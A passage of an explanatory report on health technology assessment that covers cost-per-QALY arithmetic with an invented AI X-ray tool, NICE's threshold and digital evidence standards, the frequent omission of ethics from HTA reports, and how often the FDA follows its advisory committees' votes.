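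A GRADE rating measures confidence in the evidence, not the size of a benefit, so assessors can be highly certain that a treatment does almost nothing. Gsteiger and colleagues want countries to share such scientific judgements, but HTA bodies do not all use GRADE. NICE uses it mainly for clinical guidelines, and Germany's IQWiG has its own vocabulary.

### From effects to cost per QALY

A QALY combines length and quality of life in one number. Analysts give each state of health a weight, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as death, and multiply the weight by the years a person spends in that state. Five years at a weight of 0.6 make 3 QALYs, the same as three years in full health. Patients usually rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression on a questionnaire such as EQ-5D, and a "value set" drawn from surveys of the general public turns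 each pattern of answers into a weight. NICE's *Changes to cost effectiveness threshold* (2025), a paper for its board, lists a new value set among the coming changes. The same answers can therefore produce a different number of QALYs after a revision.

NICE justifies the measure by its aim of getting the most health from a fixed budget, which requires a unit that applies to every disease. The comparison with cost is a simple ratio:

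Cost per QALY gained = (cost with the new technology − cost with the comparator) ÷ (QALYs with the new technology − QALYs with the comparator)

In the invented example, the X-ray tool costs the hospital group £90,000 a year to license and run. The 100 extra CT scans cost £100 each, or £10,000. The tool saves £40,000 of radiologists' time, so the net cost is £60,000, assuming that treatment costs the same with or without it. If each of the 20 people with an extra detected cancer gains 0.15 QALYs on average, or about eight weeks of full health, the total gain is 3 QALYs:

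£60,000 ÷ 3 = £20,000 per QALY gained

Nobody has watched these patients gain 3 QALYs. The accuracy study ended when the radiologist spotted the cancer, and the analysts took the benefit of early detection from other research. Perhaps half of the 20 patients would have gone back to their doctor a few weeks later and received the diagnosis anyway, with no harm from the delay. The real gain would then be 1.5 QALYs:

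£60,000 ÷ 1.5 = £40,000 per QALY gained

The tool is equally accurate in both calculations, and the cost per QALY doubles because of an assumption about what happens to patients without the tool. Analysts test such assumptions one at a time and also vary many at once in a simulation. If the two cases were equally likely, the expected gain would be 2.25 QALYs and the cost per QALY about £26,700. Averaging the two ratios would give a higher figure, £30,000, but analysts must average the QALYs before dividing.

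The £40,000 saving in radiologists' time is also uncertain. It may not happen if radiologists still look carefully at every image, as they should with a tool that makes mistakes. The net cost would then be £100,000, or about £33,300 per QALY even if patients gain the full 3 QALYs.

Ratios also need care when a product is cheaper and slightly worse than current care, as an AI system that replaces a second human reader might be. If the product saves £80,000 for each QALY lost, the ratio is £80,000 per QALY. A higher ratio is better in this case, because the payer saves more money for each QALY given up.

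### NICE's threshold range

The government has raised the standard range for technology appraisals from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY gained, from April 2026. According to NICE, no government had changed the range since NICE began work 26 years earlier. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), committees normally recommended medicines below the old range, also weighed factors such as uncertainty and how innovative the drug was for medicines within it, and did not consider medicines above it cost-effective.

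At £20,000 per QALY the X-ray tool falls below the new range, and at £40,000 it falls above it. The tool must yield about 1.7 QALYs a year or more to stay within the upper limit of £35,000. However, the new range applies only to technology appraisals, and NICE was still waiting for ministers to decide whether to extend it to HealthTech guidance. If the gain is 1.9 QALYs, the tool costs about £31,600 per QALY. A committee using the new range could recommend it, while one using the old range would have reason to refuse it on the same evidence.

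Ministers changed the range to support the drug industry and give patients better access to medicines, without any new finding about what a QALY costs to produce. For medicines part-way through appraisal when the range changed, NICE planned to add £5,000 to the highest cost per QALY that the committee had accepted, without further discussion. NICE expects the rise to add three to five medicines to the roughly 70 it recommends each year. *Changes to NICE regulations* reports that 53% of respondents to the UK government's consultation opposed letting ministers direct the threshold for all NICE guidance on health spending, most often out of concern for NICE's independence.

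Economists have a different objection, which is that the range is too high. Researchers estimate that the health service gains an extra QALY for about every £13,000 of its existing budget. On that estimate, the £60,000 that buys 3 QALYs from the X-ray tool would buy about 4.6 QALYs elsewhere, so the hospital group would lose health overall by adopting the tool, even though it passes the test comfortably. The estimates depend on assumptions about how deaths and illness respond to spending, but they are the most direct evidence of how much health the same money would produce elsewhere, which the threshold is supposed to reflect.

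For treatments of very rare diseases, NICE replaces its standard range with £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. It also multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 when a condition is especially severe. It normally discounts future costs and benefits by 3.5% a year, which reduces a QALY ten years from now to about 0.71, but it can use a lower rate for some treatments that cure. These adjustments address a common objection to QALYs, that a year of life should not count the same whoever receives it. They do not address a related objection from disability groups, that extending the life of someone with a lasting disability counts for less. If that person's quality-of-life weight is 0.6, an extra year of life counts as 0.6 QALYs, compared with 1 for someone in full health.

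Cost per QALY is also a poor measure for some digital products. van Kessel, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation framework for health professionals' digital health and AI technologies*, compared evidence requirements in six countries and found that QALYs remain the dominant measure of economic value, although tools for staff often help patients only indirectly. Britain and France accept alternatives. If a product's clinical results equal those of current care, analysts may compare costs alone. For benefits such as a smoother workflow, they may list costs and consequences side by side without adding them up, and leave the committee to weigh them. Roche Diagnostics, which sells software to hospitals, funded the study and would gain from wider measures of benefit. The problem is still real, because a tool that saves a radiologist an hour a day may be well worth having and yield no measurable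 QALYs.

### The nine domains

The European network of HTA bodies developed a common outline for assessments, the HTA Core Model. Economic evaluation is one of its nine domains. EU law assigns four of the nine to joint clinical assessments.

| Domain | What assessors examine | In a joint clinical assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Health problem and current use of technology | Who has the condition and how doctors treat it now | **Yes** |
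| Description and technical characteristics | What the product is and what it needs in order to work | **Yes** |
| Safety | Harms compared with existing care | **Yes** |
| Clinical effectiveness | Benefits compared with existing care | **Yes** |
| Costs and economic evaluation | Cost, use of resources and value for money | No |
| Ethical analysis | Conflicts between values, such as autonomy and fairness | No |
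| Organisational aspects | Effects on staff, training and the flow of work | No |
| Patients and social aspects | What the product means for patients' lives and relationships | No |
| Legal aspects | Consent, data protection, liability | No |

Member states can cooperate voluntarily on the other five domains, but otherwise each assesses them alone, and many national reports cover them in little depth. For the X-ray tool, a joint clinical assessment could establish how many more cancers radiologists find with it and how many more people have needless scans. It would not cover whether hospitals have enough staff to act on the extra findings, or who is liable when a radiologist dismisses a mark that turns out to be a tumour.

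### Germany's categories of added benefit

Germany's assessment of new medicines stays almost entirely within the clinical domains. Angelis and colleagues note that guidelines for economic analysis exist there but that such analysis is not standard practice. The Federal Joint Committee compares each medicine with an "appropriate comparator therapy" and places the result in one of its six categories:

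- **Major:** a lasting and large improvement that no earlier treatment had achieved, such as a cure or a substantially longer life.
- **Considerable:** a marked improvement, such as a moderately longer life or relief from serious symptoms.
- **Minor:** a moderate improvement that is more than marginal.
- **Non-quantifiable:** an added benefit exists, but the data do not show its size.
- **No added benefit proven.**
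- **Less benefit** than the comparator.

IQWiG has fixed numerical rules for the first three categories. For deaths from any cause, it uses the least favourable end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk. A value below 0.85 supports "major", a value from 0.85 to just under 0.95 supports "considerable", and anything from there to just under 1 supports "minor". Medicine A from the earlier example, with an interval of 0.57 to 0.86 against placebo, would narrowly miss "major". Medicine B, whose interval ends at 0.97, would count as "minor". If A were compared with B instead of placebo, the interval would include 1 and A would have no proven advantage in survival. The rules are stricter for less serious outcomes, and a medicine that relieves only mild symptoms cannot reach "major", however well it works.

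IQWiG also rates certainty as "proof", "indication" or "hint". One good trial normally supports an indication, and proof usually requires at least two with consistent results. The Federal Joint Committee then weighs benefits against harms across all outcomes to reach the overall category.

With this approach, the assessors do not have to put a number on how bad it is to live with an illness. However, they cannot say whether a "considerable" benefit in asthma is worth more than a "minor" one in pancreatic cancer, and the categories do not translate into a price. The cut-offs apply to relative effects, which do not show how many patients benefit. A treatment that cuts the risk of death by 30% saves 12 lives per 100 patients if 40 of them would have died without it, but only three per 10,000 if ten would have died.

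### NICE's standards for digital products

Most digital products reach hospitals without a full appraisal, and local buyers have to judge them. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) is a guide for those buyers and for companies that want to sell to them. Buyers are free to ignore it. NICE last updated it in August 2022, adding requirements for AI, and planned to review it every year. In spring 2026 NICE's *Digital health* page still directed developers to it.

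NICE sorts products into three tiers by intended purpose, which it uses as a proxy for the harm they could do. The four groups in Tier C follow an international scheme for classifying medical software.

| Tier and function | Example | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|
| **A:** saves money or staff time, with no measurable effect on individual patients' health | Electronic prescribing without advice on individual patients | Successful pilot in UK care |
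| **B:** supports communication, health diaries or general health advice | Messaging apps, mood diaries | Successful pilot in UK care |
| **C, inform:** supplies data or personal advice for later use | Blood pressure records for a doctor to review | Pilot, plus real-world evaluation or a study of test accuracy |
| **C, drive:** guides the next test or treatment | Heart-rate analysis that helps a doctor diagnose an irregular rhythm | Pilot, plus at least one high-quality study in a setting relevant to the UK |
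| **C, diagnose:** prompts immediate or near-term action on a diagnosis | Image analysis in acute stroke | Pilot, plus at least one high-quality study of accuracy or agreement with current practice |
| **C, treat:** provides therapy | An app that detects interrupted breathing and wakes the sleeper | Pilot, plus at least one high-quality experimental or quasi-experimental study, preferably a randomised trial |

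The framework contains 21 standards, and most apply to all three tiers. Every company should describe the current and proposed ways of working and analyse the effect on the buyer's budget. In tiers B and C, companies must also show that UK professionals find the product credible and that any health information it contains is reliable. Only tier C products need effectiveness studies. In any tier, NICE asks for a cost-effectiveness analysis when the product is expensive for the buyer. The X-ray tool, at a net £60,000 a year for one hospital group, might need only the budget analysis, while a national contract for the same software would probably need both.

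The X-ray tool belongs in tier C, probably in the "drive" group, because its marks help a radiologist decide what to do next. Its maker could offer a study of its accuracy against a reliable reference test. But NICE warns that accuracy alone does not prove clinical usefulness, and that companies may need to link it to studies of what happens to patients after the result. That link is where the cost in the invented example went from £20,000 to £40,000 per QALY. NICE expects buyers to tolerate less uncertainty where a missed or late diagnosis could kill or disable a patient.

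The framework sets requirements for AI at three points in a product's life. During design, the company should identify its training and validation data, including their size and source, how people labelled them, and whether the patients in them resemble those who will use the product. It should also describe what it did to reduce bias and state how much professional oversight the tool needs, from a check of every output to periodic review of trends. Before the tool influences care, the hospital may run it in "silent mode", where it processes local patients' data but staff do not act on the results. After adoption, the company and the buyer should agree how often to retrain the algorithm, how to detect falling performance, including in particular groups of patients, and who must be told about it.

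These requirements vary a good deal in strength. Silent mode is probably the most useful because it measures the tool on the hospital's own patients, but NICE says only that evidence "may include" it. On bias, NICE asks a company to describe its efforts. A company could meet that standard with a careful account of its design process and never report whether the tool misses more cancers in women than in men. Only a company that claims to reduce health inequalities has to show evidence of that effect.

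For products at an early stage, NICE suggests a reduced set of 16 standards in programmes that gather evidence while the product is in use. The five standards it drops include effectiveness, real-world evidence and both economic analyses. NICE's HealthTech programme has a similar route, called early use, in which NICE can conditionally recommend a product for a fixed period while its maker collects the missing data. This is sensible for a promising tool, provided that somebody collects the data and acts on them.

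NICE has also endorsed CHEERS-AI, a checklist for published economic studies of AI. Pharmaphorum's *NICE trumpets new standard for health AI evaluations* reports that researchers should state whether a health worker makes the final decision, how the AI learns over time and what data its developers trained it on. The checklist improves reporting, but a study can meet every item and still rest on a poor assumption about how many patients benefit.

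These standards depend on a product having a definite purpose. The same chatbot could belong in tier B when it gives general advice on sleep, in the "inform" group of tier C when it tailors that advice to one person, and in the "diagnose" group when someone asks it what a rash is. NICE wants buyers to consider likely use as well as the maker's stated intention, which would push a general-purpose model towards the strictest group. Its maker would then have to supply a study for each condition. NICE calls for a new evaluation when a product's purpose changes. If the company retrains the algorithm for the same purpose, it only has to report changes in performance as agreed with the buyer.

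## What do assessments leave out, and how does the question get narrowed?

HTA bodies recognise nine domains that a complete assessment could cover, but few of their reports cover all nine. McLaughlin, Abeer and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics of published mini and rapid health technology assessments reports*, recorded which subjects were examined in rapid reviews and mini-HTAs, the short formats that agencies use when a ministry or hospital wants an answer quickly. They took all but three of their reports from the International HTA Database, to which agencies upload their own work. The final sample had 203 reports, which 21 agencies in 14 countries published between 2014 and April 2024.

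The table gives the share of these reports in which the writers examined a subject in full.

| Subject | Share of the 203 reports |
|---|---|
| Clinical effectiveness | 99% |
| Safety | 82.3% |
| Description of the technology | 78.8% |
| Review of existing cost-effectiveness studies | 66.5% |
| New economic evaluation | 23.2% |
| Ethical analysis | 16.8% |
| Legal aspects | 12.3% |
| Effect on the budget | 10.8% |

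About 34 reports contain a full ethical analysis and about 25 a full legal one. Reports on devices covered ethics more often (22.6%) than those on procedures (13.4%) or drugs (10.7%). The researchers excluded reports that covered only one domain, most of which would have been clinical, so the table probably makes agencies' quick assessments look broader than they are. They also counted brief treatment of a subject separately as "partial", so some of the remaining reports may have a few sentences on ethics.

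Leaving a subject out of an assessment matters less if the writers explain why. But 128 reports contained neither a new economic evaluation nor a budget analysis, and in about 116 of them the writers gave no reason. Payers often badly need the budget analysis, as Spain's pricing committee did when it refused cancer medicines largely because of their cost.

Longer reports cover more topics. *Ethics domains in full health technology assessment reports* (Kahrass, Schnarr and colleagues, 2025) cites coverage of 52 to 65% for the non-clinical domains, especially ethics, law and social aspects, compared with 100% for clinical domains and more than 85% for economic ones. These figures are old, coming from a 2017 European mapping and a 2008 German article. The study could not update them because it deliberately looked for agencies that publish "full" reports, which include ethical, legal, social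 and organisational aspects. It searched the websites of 57 agencies in 36 countries and analysed 39 reports from seven agencies, with at most ten from any one agency.

Among the reports in the sample that covered ethics, the treatment was uneven. The ethics sections ranged from half a page to 65 pages. Some teams found three to six concerns and others more than fifty, and few defined what they meant by an "issue" or a "challenge". The main conclusion addressed the ethical findings in 72% of the reports, but in only half of those from Switzerland, Sweden and Norway.

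*Inclusion and use of ethical analysis in health technology assessment reports* (Gallagher, Scarfe and colleagues, 2026) covers 190 reports on genetic tests and screening programmes, a field with obvious ethical questions. The reports came from 18 countries and were published between January 2013 and June 2023. The researchers searched them for terms such as "ethic", "equity", "justice" and "autonomy". Only 75 reports (39%) mentioned ethics at all, although 169 of the 190 came from places whose HTA guidelines cover how to address it. Of those 75, 49 mentioned ethics only under some other heading.

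The 39% may still be too low, because the researchers had only English summaries for 98 of the reports, and 15 of those touched on ethics. Of the 92 full reports in English, 60 did, or about 65%, which matches the top of the older range. But when the researchers machine-translated samples of the original reports, the treatment of ethics largely agreed with the summaries. Part of the gap may therefore reflect national practice. Spain alone supplied 58 reports, 36 of them on population screening, where ethics seldom came up.

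The field's official position is that ethics belongs in HTA. An interest group in its international professional society has worked on the subject since 2005, and *Connecting minds and catalyzing collaboration*, an article about the society's groups, treats ethical inquiry as a fundamental component of assessment. Hofmann (2014), in *Why not integrate ethics in HTA*, asked why only a few reports included ethics after almost 40 years of good intentions and with many methods to choose from.

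### From the mandate to the question

Parts of a question drop out at several points between a minister's request and the published report, usually without anyone deciding that the question is unimportant. Each omission can look reasonable to the people responsible for it.

HTA started with a wider brief than most agencies now have. *Defining early health technology assessment* (Goodman, 2025) quotes a 1976 definition of technology assessment as the study of effects on society, above all those that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". In February 1975 the US Congress had asked its new Office of Technology Assessment what justification to require before costly medical technologies came into use. According to *Assessing health technologies in a changing world* (Blume, 2009), the staff, under David Banta, interpreted this broadly. Their first report on health proposed examining a technology's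 likely effects while it was still in development, including questions of justice, fairness and access.

Their second report dealt with the CT scanner, an expensive machine that hospitals were buying with little evidence that it helped patients. Congress cared mainly about safety, efficacy and cost, and the report covered only those. Staff of the office's congressional board had discouraged it from examining the wider social consequences, which they considered political. Blume heard about the staff's role from Banta himself some thirty years later, so that part is one participant's recollection. The evidence that the scope changed between the two reports does not depend on it.

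Today, a law or remit usually sets the limits of an assessment. Goodman thinks the scope of health technology assessment (HTA) remains confined because agencies can normally assess only what their mandates allow. The clearest example is the EU's joint clinical assessments, which leave out costs, ethics and law by design.

A mandate can also allow assessors to cover ethics but not to reach a conclusion. *Ethical issues in autologous stem cell transplantation (ASCT) in advanced breast cancer*, a review connected with Germany's IQWiG, gathers the published moral arguments about a harsh cancer treatment and does not judge between them. The review explains that IQWiG is separate from the bodies that decide, and this separation left the ethical weighing to others. European guidance holds that in such cases it "may be enough to describe" the values and arguments. *Assessment vs. appraisal of ethical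 aspects of health technology assessment* (Sandman and Heintz, 2014) questions whether ethical work can be divided so strictly between assessors and decision-makers.

The choice of PICO narrows the question more than the mandate does, and fewer people notice it. Cochlear implants, which give deaf people a sense of sound by stimulating the hearing nerve, are an example. Deaf people who sign have protested against implanting children since the 1970s. Many regard deafness as the basis of a culture with its own language, and see implants as a threat to it. In May 1995 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened a panel to summarise what was known about the devices. Ten of its fourteen members were specialists in ear medicine, hearing science or biomedical engineering. According to Blume, the panel addressed its findings to "families whose philosophy of communication is dedicated to spoken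 discourse" and stated that it had not directly dealt with sign language.

The panel was not an HTA body, but its scope is easy to put in PICO terms. If the population is families who have already chosen speech, sign language cannot be the comparator, and a child's place in a signing community will not be among the outcomes. The panel never had to argue that sign language was worse. Blume writes that it avoided the controversy altogether by defining the question as it did.

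Lehoux and Blume (2000), in *Technology assessment and the sociopolitics of health technologies*, had already used the implants to compare the aims of HTA with its usual practice. They found that social, political and ethical aspects were among its main objectives but received little attention. The technical parts of a report also involve such choices. Hofmann, Cleemput and colleagues (2014) went through the HTA process with a panel of experts and identified numerous value judgements. Abrishami, Oortwijn and Hofmann (2017), in *Ethics in HTA*, give as examples how many years to follow patients, which outcome measure to use, whether to count costs outside the health system, and where to set the cost-effectiveness threshold. Writers often don't explain these choices, although the choices can change who gets treatment.

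### Template, evidence and deadline

Once the question is fixed, the writers choose a report format, and each format has a set list of contents. *Methods for the health technology assessment of complex interventions* (Baghbanian, Carter and Merlin, 2025) draws on a survey of the agencies in the international network for health technology assessment (HTA). A rapid review always covers the health problem, the technology, safety and clinical effectiveness. A mini-HTA adds costs, and a full report adds ethics and organisation. In the network's definition, as McLaughlin and colleagues give it, a full report includes organisation but not ethics. Under either definition, an agency can publish a "full" assessment without examining the law or how the technology affects patients' social lives.

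Baghbanian and colleagues studied assessments of complex interventions, such as screening programmes and palliative care, where the result depends on many interacting parts and on the setting. The case for a broad assessment is strongest for these interventions. The researchers found 19 documents on how to assess them and 16 on how people had done so. All the domains carried equal weight in the theoretical literature, but in practice assessors concentrated on cost-effectiveness, clinical effectiveness and organisation, and gave less attention to ethics and law, much as they do for simpler products.

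Assessors also depend on what others have published. Llinàs-Mallol, Estrada Sabadell and colleagues (2025), in *Changing The Focus*, searched for literature on the ethical, legal, social and organisational side of genetic testing for hearing loss present at birth. They found 452 references and could use four, which yielded eight points, half of them ethical. A similar search on taking small tissue samples to establish a cause of death produced 903 references, 25 of them usable, and 43 points. These searches are difficult partly because authors use different words for the same concern and databases index it inconsistently. But if an agency relies on published discussion, the length of its list of concerns will also reflect how much people have written about a technology, so a new technology with serious problems may have a short list.

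Blume, describing his work with Lehoux, says agencies came to rely on pooling published randomised trials because medicine prefers such trials. This method limits assessors to technologies already in clinical use and to the outcomes that trial designers chose. Lehoux and Blume add that the available data tend to reflect the views of doctors, managers and payers, who have the most influence over what gets measured.

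Deadlines also limit what assessments cover. In a 2013 survey that McLaughlin and colleagues cite, agencies took an average of nine months to produce a full report and four to produce a mini-HTA (a short health technology assessment). When time is short, agencies simplify their work on the core question, clinical effectiveness, and mostly drop ethics and law, which they might have been able to cover more briefly instead. Only 20.9% of the short reports that covered clinical effectiveness described a systematic review, and 37.8% described no more than a general literature search. Institutes that test AI models shortly before release work under similar time pressure.

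Asking more people also takes staff. In Argentina, public consultation improved the final versions of rapid assessments, but it required a part-time manager and a full-time assistant, which many agencies could not spare. Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, though, because about a third of the full English-language reports that Gallagher and colleagues read did not mention ethics either.

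### Training, and the need to withstand attack

Health technology assessment (HTA) teams know how to find flaws in a trial, but far fewer have anyone trained to judge an argument about privacy. Among the reasons in the literature for skipping ethics, Kahrass and colleagues list a lack of competence in the team and the absence of standard methods. According to *Steps toward improving ethical evaluation in health technology assessment*, agencies often fail to adopt the existing guidance because most of it is complicated and requires expertise, time and money that they may not have. Few agencies systematically include ethicists, according to *Advanced therapy medicinal products*, and most improvise. Hofmann's explanations include the position of ethicists as "professional strangers" in HTA and the assumption that an economic analysis already deals with the ethical issues.

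Teams that do take on ethics tend to rely on the method they know, reviewing literature. The ethics part of all 39 full reports that Kahrass and colleagues studied drew on a literature review, but the writers consulted outsiders such as patients or professionals for only 30% of them. A literature review can show which objections people have raised, though somebody still has to decide how much each one should count.

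Lehoux and Blume thought a lack of skills was a smaller cause of these omissions than the need to be believed. Health technology assessment (HTA) was a new field advising powerful institutions, and its practitioners had influence only as long as doctors and officials accepted them as objective. Lehoux and Blume argued that experts in that position will stress that their work is free of values and "seek refuge" behind hard evidence. *The moral economy of health technology assessment* (Ducey, Thompson and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with HTA professionals in Canada, some of whom resisted including ethical issues. Kahrass and colleagues report a related fear that "soft" material would bias decisions that ought to rest on clinical and economic data. *Why is it so difficult to integrate ethics in Health Technology Assessment*, by Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, goes further and claims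 that ethics is often absent because of ideas about what counts as knowledge.

Meeting the same need also makes a report easier to defend against a manufacturer. A company that loses sales has reason to look for weak points. It can dispute a pooled result from several trials only on technical grounds, but it could dismiss a statement that a test would burden families as the assessors' opinion. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Blume's examples concern politicians and professional groups, and he describes no agency that dropped a question because it feared a lawsuit.

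### Newborn screening

Many countries test a few drops of every baby's blood within days of birth to find serious childhood conditions early enough to treat them. Genomic sequencing, which reads a large part or all of a person's DNA, could allow screening for hundreds more conditions. One Italian region has introduced it for newborns, and the United Kingdom plans to.

Gallagher and colleagues set out the questions that sequencing raises beyond those of ordinary screening. A baby's genetic information also concerns parents and other relatives. Someone has to protect it, and others might use it to discriminate. Laboratories will find variants whose meaning nobody knows, and variants that can cause disease but never will in that child. Both can lead to anxiety and needless care.

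A conventional PICO for such a programme would probably compare newborns who are sequenced with those who have the existing test, on cases found, the children's health and costs. Needless care can be included as a harm among the outcomes, if someone collects the data. The effects on a sister who learns she may carry the same variant are left out because she is not in the population. Privacy does not fit naturally into any of the four elements.

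Few HTA bodies have assessed any genomic testing, so Gallagher and colleagues looked for precedents in related programmes. Their counts cover all 190 reports.

| What the researchers looked for | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Local HTA guidelines include advice on ethics | 169 |
| Ethics or a related theme mentioned anywhere | 75 |
| Ethical issues in the findings or discussion | 54 |
| Ethics taken into account in the conclusion | 22 |
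| Ethical considerations among the reasons for the recommendation | 24 |

Assessors raised many of the right ethical questions but answered far fewer. Equity, harm and autonomy came up most often, followed by confidentiality, stigma and decisions about having children. Only a minority of writers compared the issues with one another or proposed a remedy, and when a recommendation did address ethics, it generally covered only one of several issues the writers had discussed. In five reports, the recommendation was only that the decision-maker would need to consider "a range of ethical factors" if the application succeeded. In another, the writers stated that an ethical perspective could not inform approval.

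The narrowing is sometimes visible within a single report. Twenty-two reports, 18 of them Australian, described submissions from, or consultations with, patient groups, professional bodies and others. These contributors often raised ethical concerns, but the concerns did not always appear in the ethics section or the summary of the committee's discussion.

Ethics came up in 11 of the 18 reports on newborn screening and was among the reasons for the recommendation in six. That is a third, compared with 13% for the whole sample, so assessors do respond when the ethical problem is obvious. In the other 12 reports, the researchers could not find that ethics had affected the advice. (The article's table of influence gives these six as out of 74 reports, but its row of totals is out of order, and the other tables give 18.)

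Better guidelines alone may not help much. Gallagher and colleagues found no link between comprehensive guidance on ethics and a recorded influence on the decision. They did find a link for reports with a full ethics chapter or a separate ethical analysis, but only five reports had either. Committees may also discuss ethics at length without recording it, so outsiders cannot tell whether they discussed it carefully or not at all.

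### The case for a narrow question

The economist Anthony Culyer has defended a limited form of health technology assessment (HTA), and Abrishami and colleagues report his argument in order to dispute it. Culyer holds that not every assessment needs ethical analysis, and that specific moral judgements belong to decision-makers and their advisers. He thinks it would be unethical for analysts to prescribe them. His point is serious because an unelected team that writes moral conclusions into a technical report may pass off its own opinions as findings, and a minister can then use the report to avoid responsibility for the decision.

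Reliability is another reason to narrow the question. Goodman lists 33 effects that a hospital network might examine before it buys an AI platform to run its information technology. They range from patient outcomes and staffing to energy use, labour protections and manipulative techniques. No agency could study them all properly in four months, and for many there would be nothing to study yet. A payer may be better off with four sound answers than with guesses about all 33.

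A fixed set of questions also lets payers compare products and lets countries share the work. EU states can use the same clinical report partly because it leaves out money and ethics, on which they disagree. Blume's own example lends this some support. He argues that because the experience of deafness differs so much between countries, the value of an implant must differ too, and that is a reason for each country to judge it for itself.

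Bodies that took a wide view of cochlear implants achieved little. In 1994, after a group of deaf activists and academics approached it, France's national ethics committee concluded that all deaf children should have access to sign language from an early age, whether or not they later received an implant. The opinion pleased the Deaf community but not the medical profession, and according to Blume it had little or no effect. In the Netherlands, a forum brought implant teams, parents and the Deaf community together from 1995. It worked until 1997, when its search for agreement appeared to be delaying the minister's approval of public funding. Once the funding came through in 1999, the implant teams lost interest and the forum collapsed.

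This defence applies to well-run narrow assessments, but many of the short reports fall below that standard, so speed is their strongest remaining advantage. If only a fifth of them describe a systematic review of clinical effectiveness, agencies are not using the time they save by leaving out ethics to answer the central question thoroughly. McLaughlin and colleagues also found that methods, and descriptions of them, varied so much that comparing agencies would often be difficult.

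The claim that avoiding contested matters protects an agency's authority is weaker still. In the early 1990s a Canadian trial indicated that yearly mammograms helped women in their fifties but not in their forties. Radiologists attacked the study in the press and at conferences, and some hinted at fraud. The US Senate eventually voted to restore screening for younger women, against the advice of the NIH. Narrow, quantitative evidence influenced the debate while doctors and epidemiologists were arguing among themselves, but had much less influence once politicians took over. An agency that avoids contested matters keeps its authority only while everyone else avoids them too. Blume contrasts this with NICE, which concluded early on that support for its guidelines would depend on its procedures, and built in repeated consultation with the people affected.

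Abrishami and colleagues, one of whom works for the Dutch National Health Care Institute, would set the scope of each assessment by which questions are relevant to the product. A new cholesterol drug much like the existing ones may need no elaborate ethical analysis. But assessors can only know that after checking how it would affect the budget and who would benefit, so they have to look briefly at the wider questions first. Abrishami and colleagues also doubt that a narrow report leaves the decision-maker free to judge. A cost-effectiveness figure can influence a minister more than an open discussion of values, because it looks impartial, while the minister can follow personal feeling or convenience on everything the figure leaves out. Their position seems the most workable of those proposed, because it spares most products a long ethical inquiry and would identify newborn sequencing as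 needing one at the start.

### Listing the unanswered questions

An agency could keep its question narrow and publish the questions it did not answer. This would take a few days at most and would address the complaint about unexplained gaps. The NIH panel did roughly this when it stated that it had left sign language aside, so a careful reader could see the gap. But parents still could not learn whether sign language would have changed the panel's conclusions, and the signing community still objected that the panel had asked the wrong question. The five genetic reports that referred to "a range of ethical factors" were even less useful, because the decision-maker had to guess which factors mattered most.

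The German review of stem cell treatment is a better model because it gives an appraisal committee moral arguments to work with. It organized the published arguments using Hofmann's list of questions and presented them to decision-makers alongside the clinical results.

A useful list of omitted questions would include why the assessors left each one out, who could answer it, and whether the answer might change the recommendation. For newborn sequencing, an agency might write that it had not considered whether parents may decline some results, that an ethics committee should settle this before screening begins, and that the programme would report fewer cases if many parents declined. The last point is the most valuable because it connects the ethical question to a number the payer already cares about.

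Lists of what an assessment left out have two weaknesses that better drafting will not fix. They cannot include what the assessors failed to notice, and a panel made up mostly of ear specialists and engineers will overlook things that a parent who uses sign language would not. They also cover only missing subjects, while many of the value judgements that Abrishami and colleagues describe are in the parts the agency did complete. A note that "ethical aspects were outside the scope" could even mislead readers by suggesting that the cost per QALY beside it involved no value judgements.

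The list of unanswered questions at the back of a report also needs a reader who has to act on it. Gallagher and colleagues found ethical points that were prominent in the body of a report but absent from its executive summary, which may be all that a busy official reads. Germany's Federal Joint Committee publishes its reasons, so someone there is likely to notice an open question. Spain's pricing committee rarely cited the official reports, so it would probably have made little use of such a list.

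## Is the advice followed, and what happens when it is unwelcome?

Spain's pricing committee may not be typical. In several other systems, final decisions match the advice most of the time. Researchers call the share of matching decisions concordance, and many of their figures are close to 80% or 90%. These figures are weaker evidence of influence than they look. They also describe ordinary years, and several American advisory bodies worked normally for years before losing their funding, members or independence in a dispute.

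### Votes of the FDA's committees

The fullest record of whether such advice is followed comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and devices. Before a difficult decision, the FDA can convene a committee of outside doctors and scientists, along with representatives of patients, consumers or industry. The committee discusses the evidence in public and usually votes, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

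Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed the minutes of all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021 and the agency's later actions. Excluding ties and votes that a later vote replaced, the FDA acted in line with 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. The rate was almost the same for new drugs, new uses of existing drugs and safety measures. It was lower, at six out of eight, for votes on whether to withdraw a cancer drug or other product approved early on limited evidence.

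The FDA went against its advisory committees more often when they opposed a drug than when they supported one. By November 2022 it had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that a committee supported (97%), but had turned down only 40 of the 60 that a committee opposed (67%). It approved two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, although its advisers had voted to wait for trial results. The best-known case is aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease that the FDA approved in 2021 after a nearly unanimous vote against it.

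An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), appears to show the opposite pattern. It examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA went against the committee in 22% of them, and in three quarters of those cases it was stricter than its advisers, according to a summary by RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation.

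Most of the difference probably comes from how long the researchers followed each product. Zhang and colleagues did so for a year. In Daval and colleagues' sample, the FDA and its committees disagreed on 30 new drugs after one year, and in 22 of them (73%) the FDA had not approved a drug the committee supported. Over the following years, companies submitted more data, and the FDA approved drugs that had received favourable votes as well as drugs that had received unfavourable ones. The median wait for approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. The FDA was therefore stricter than its advisers after one year and more lenient after several.

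The FDA was also less likely to overrule a united panel than a divided one, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*, which covers the same research. Few of the votes in that sample were on medical devices, and Daval and colleagues left device votes out, so much less is known about how often the FDA follows its device panels.

### Germany's contested cases

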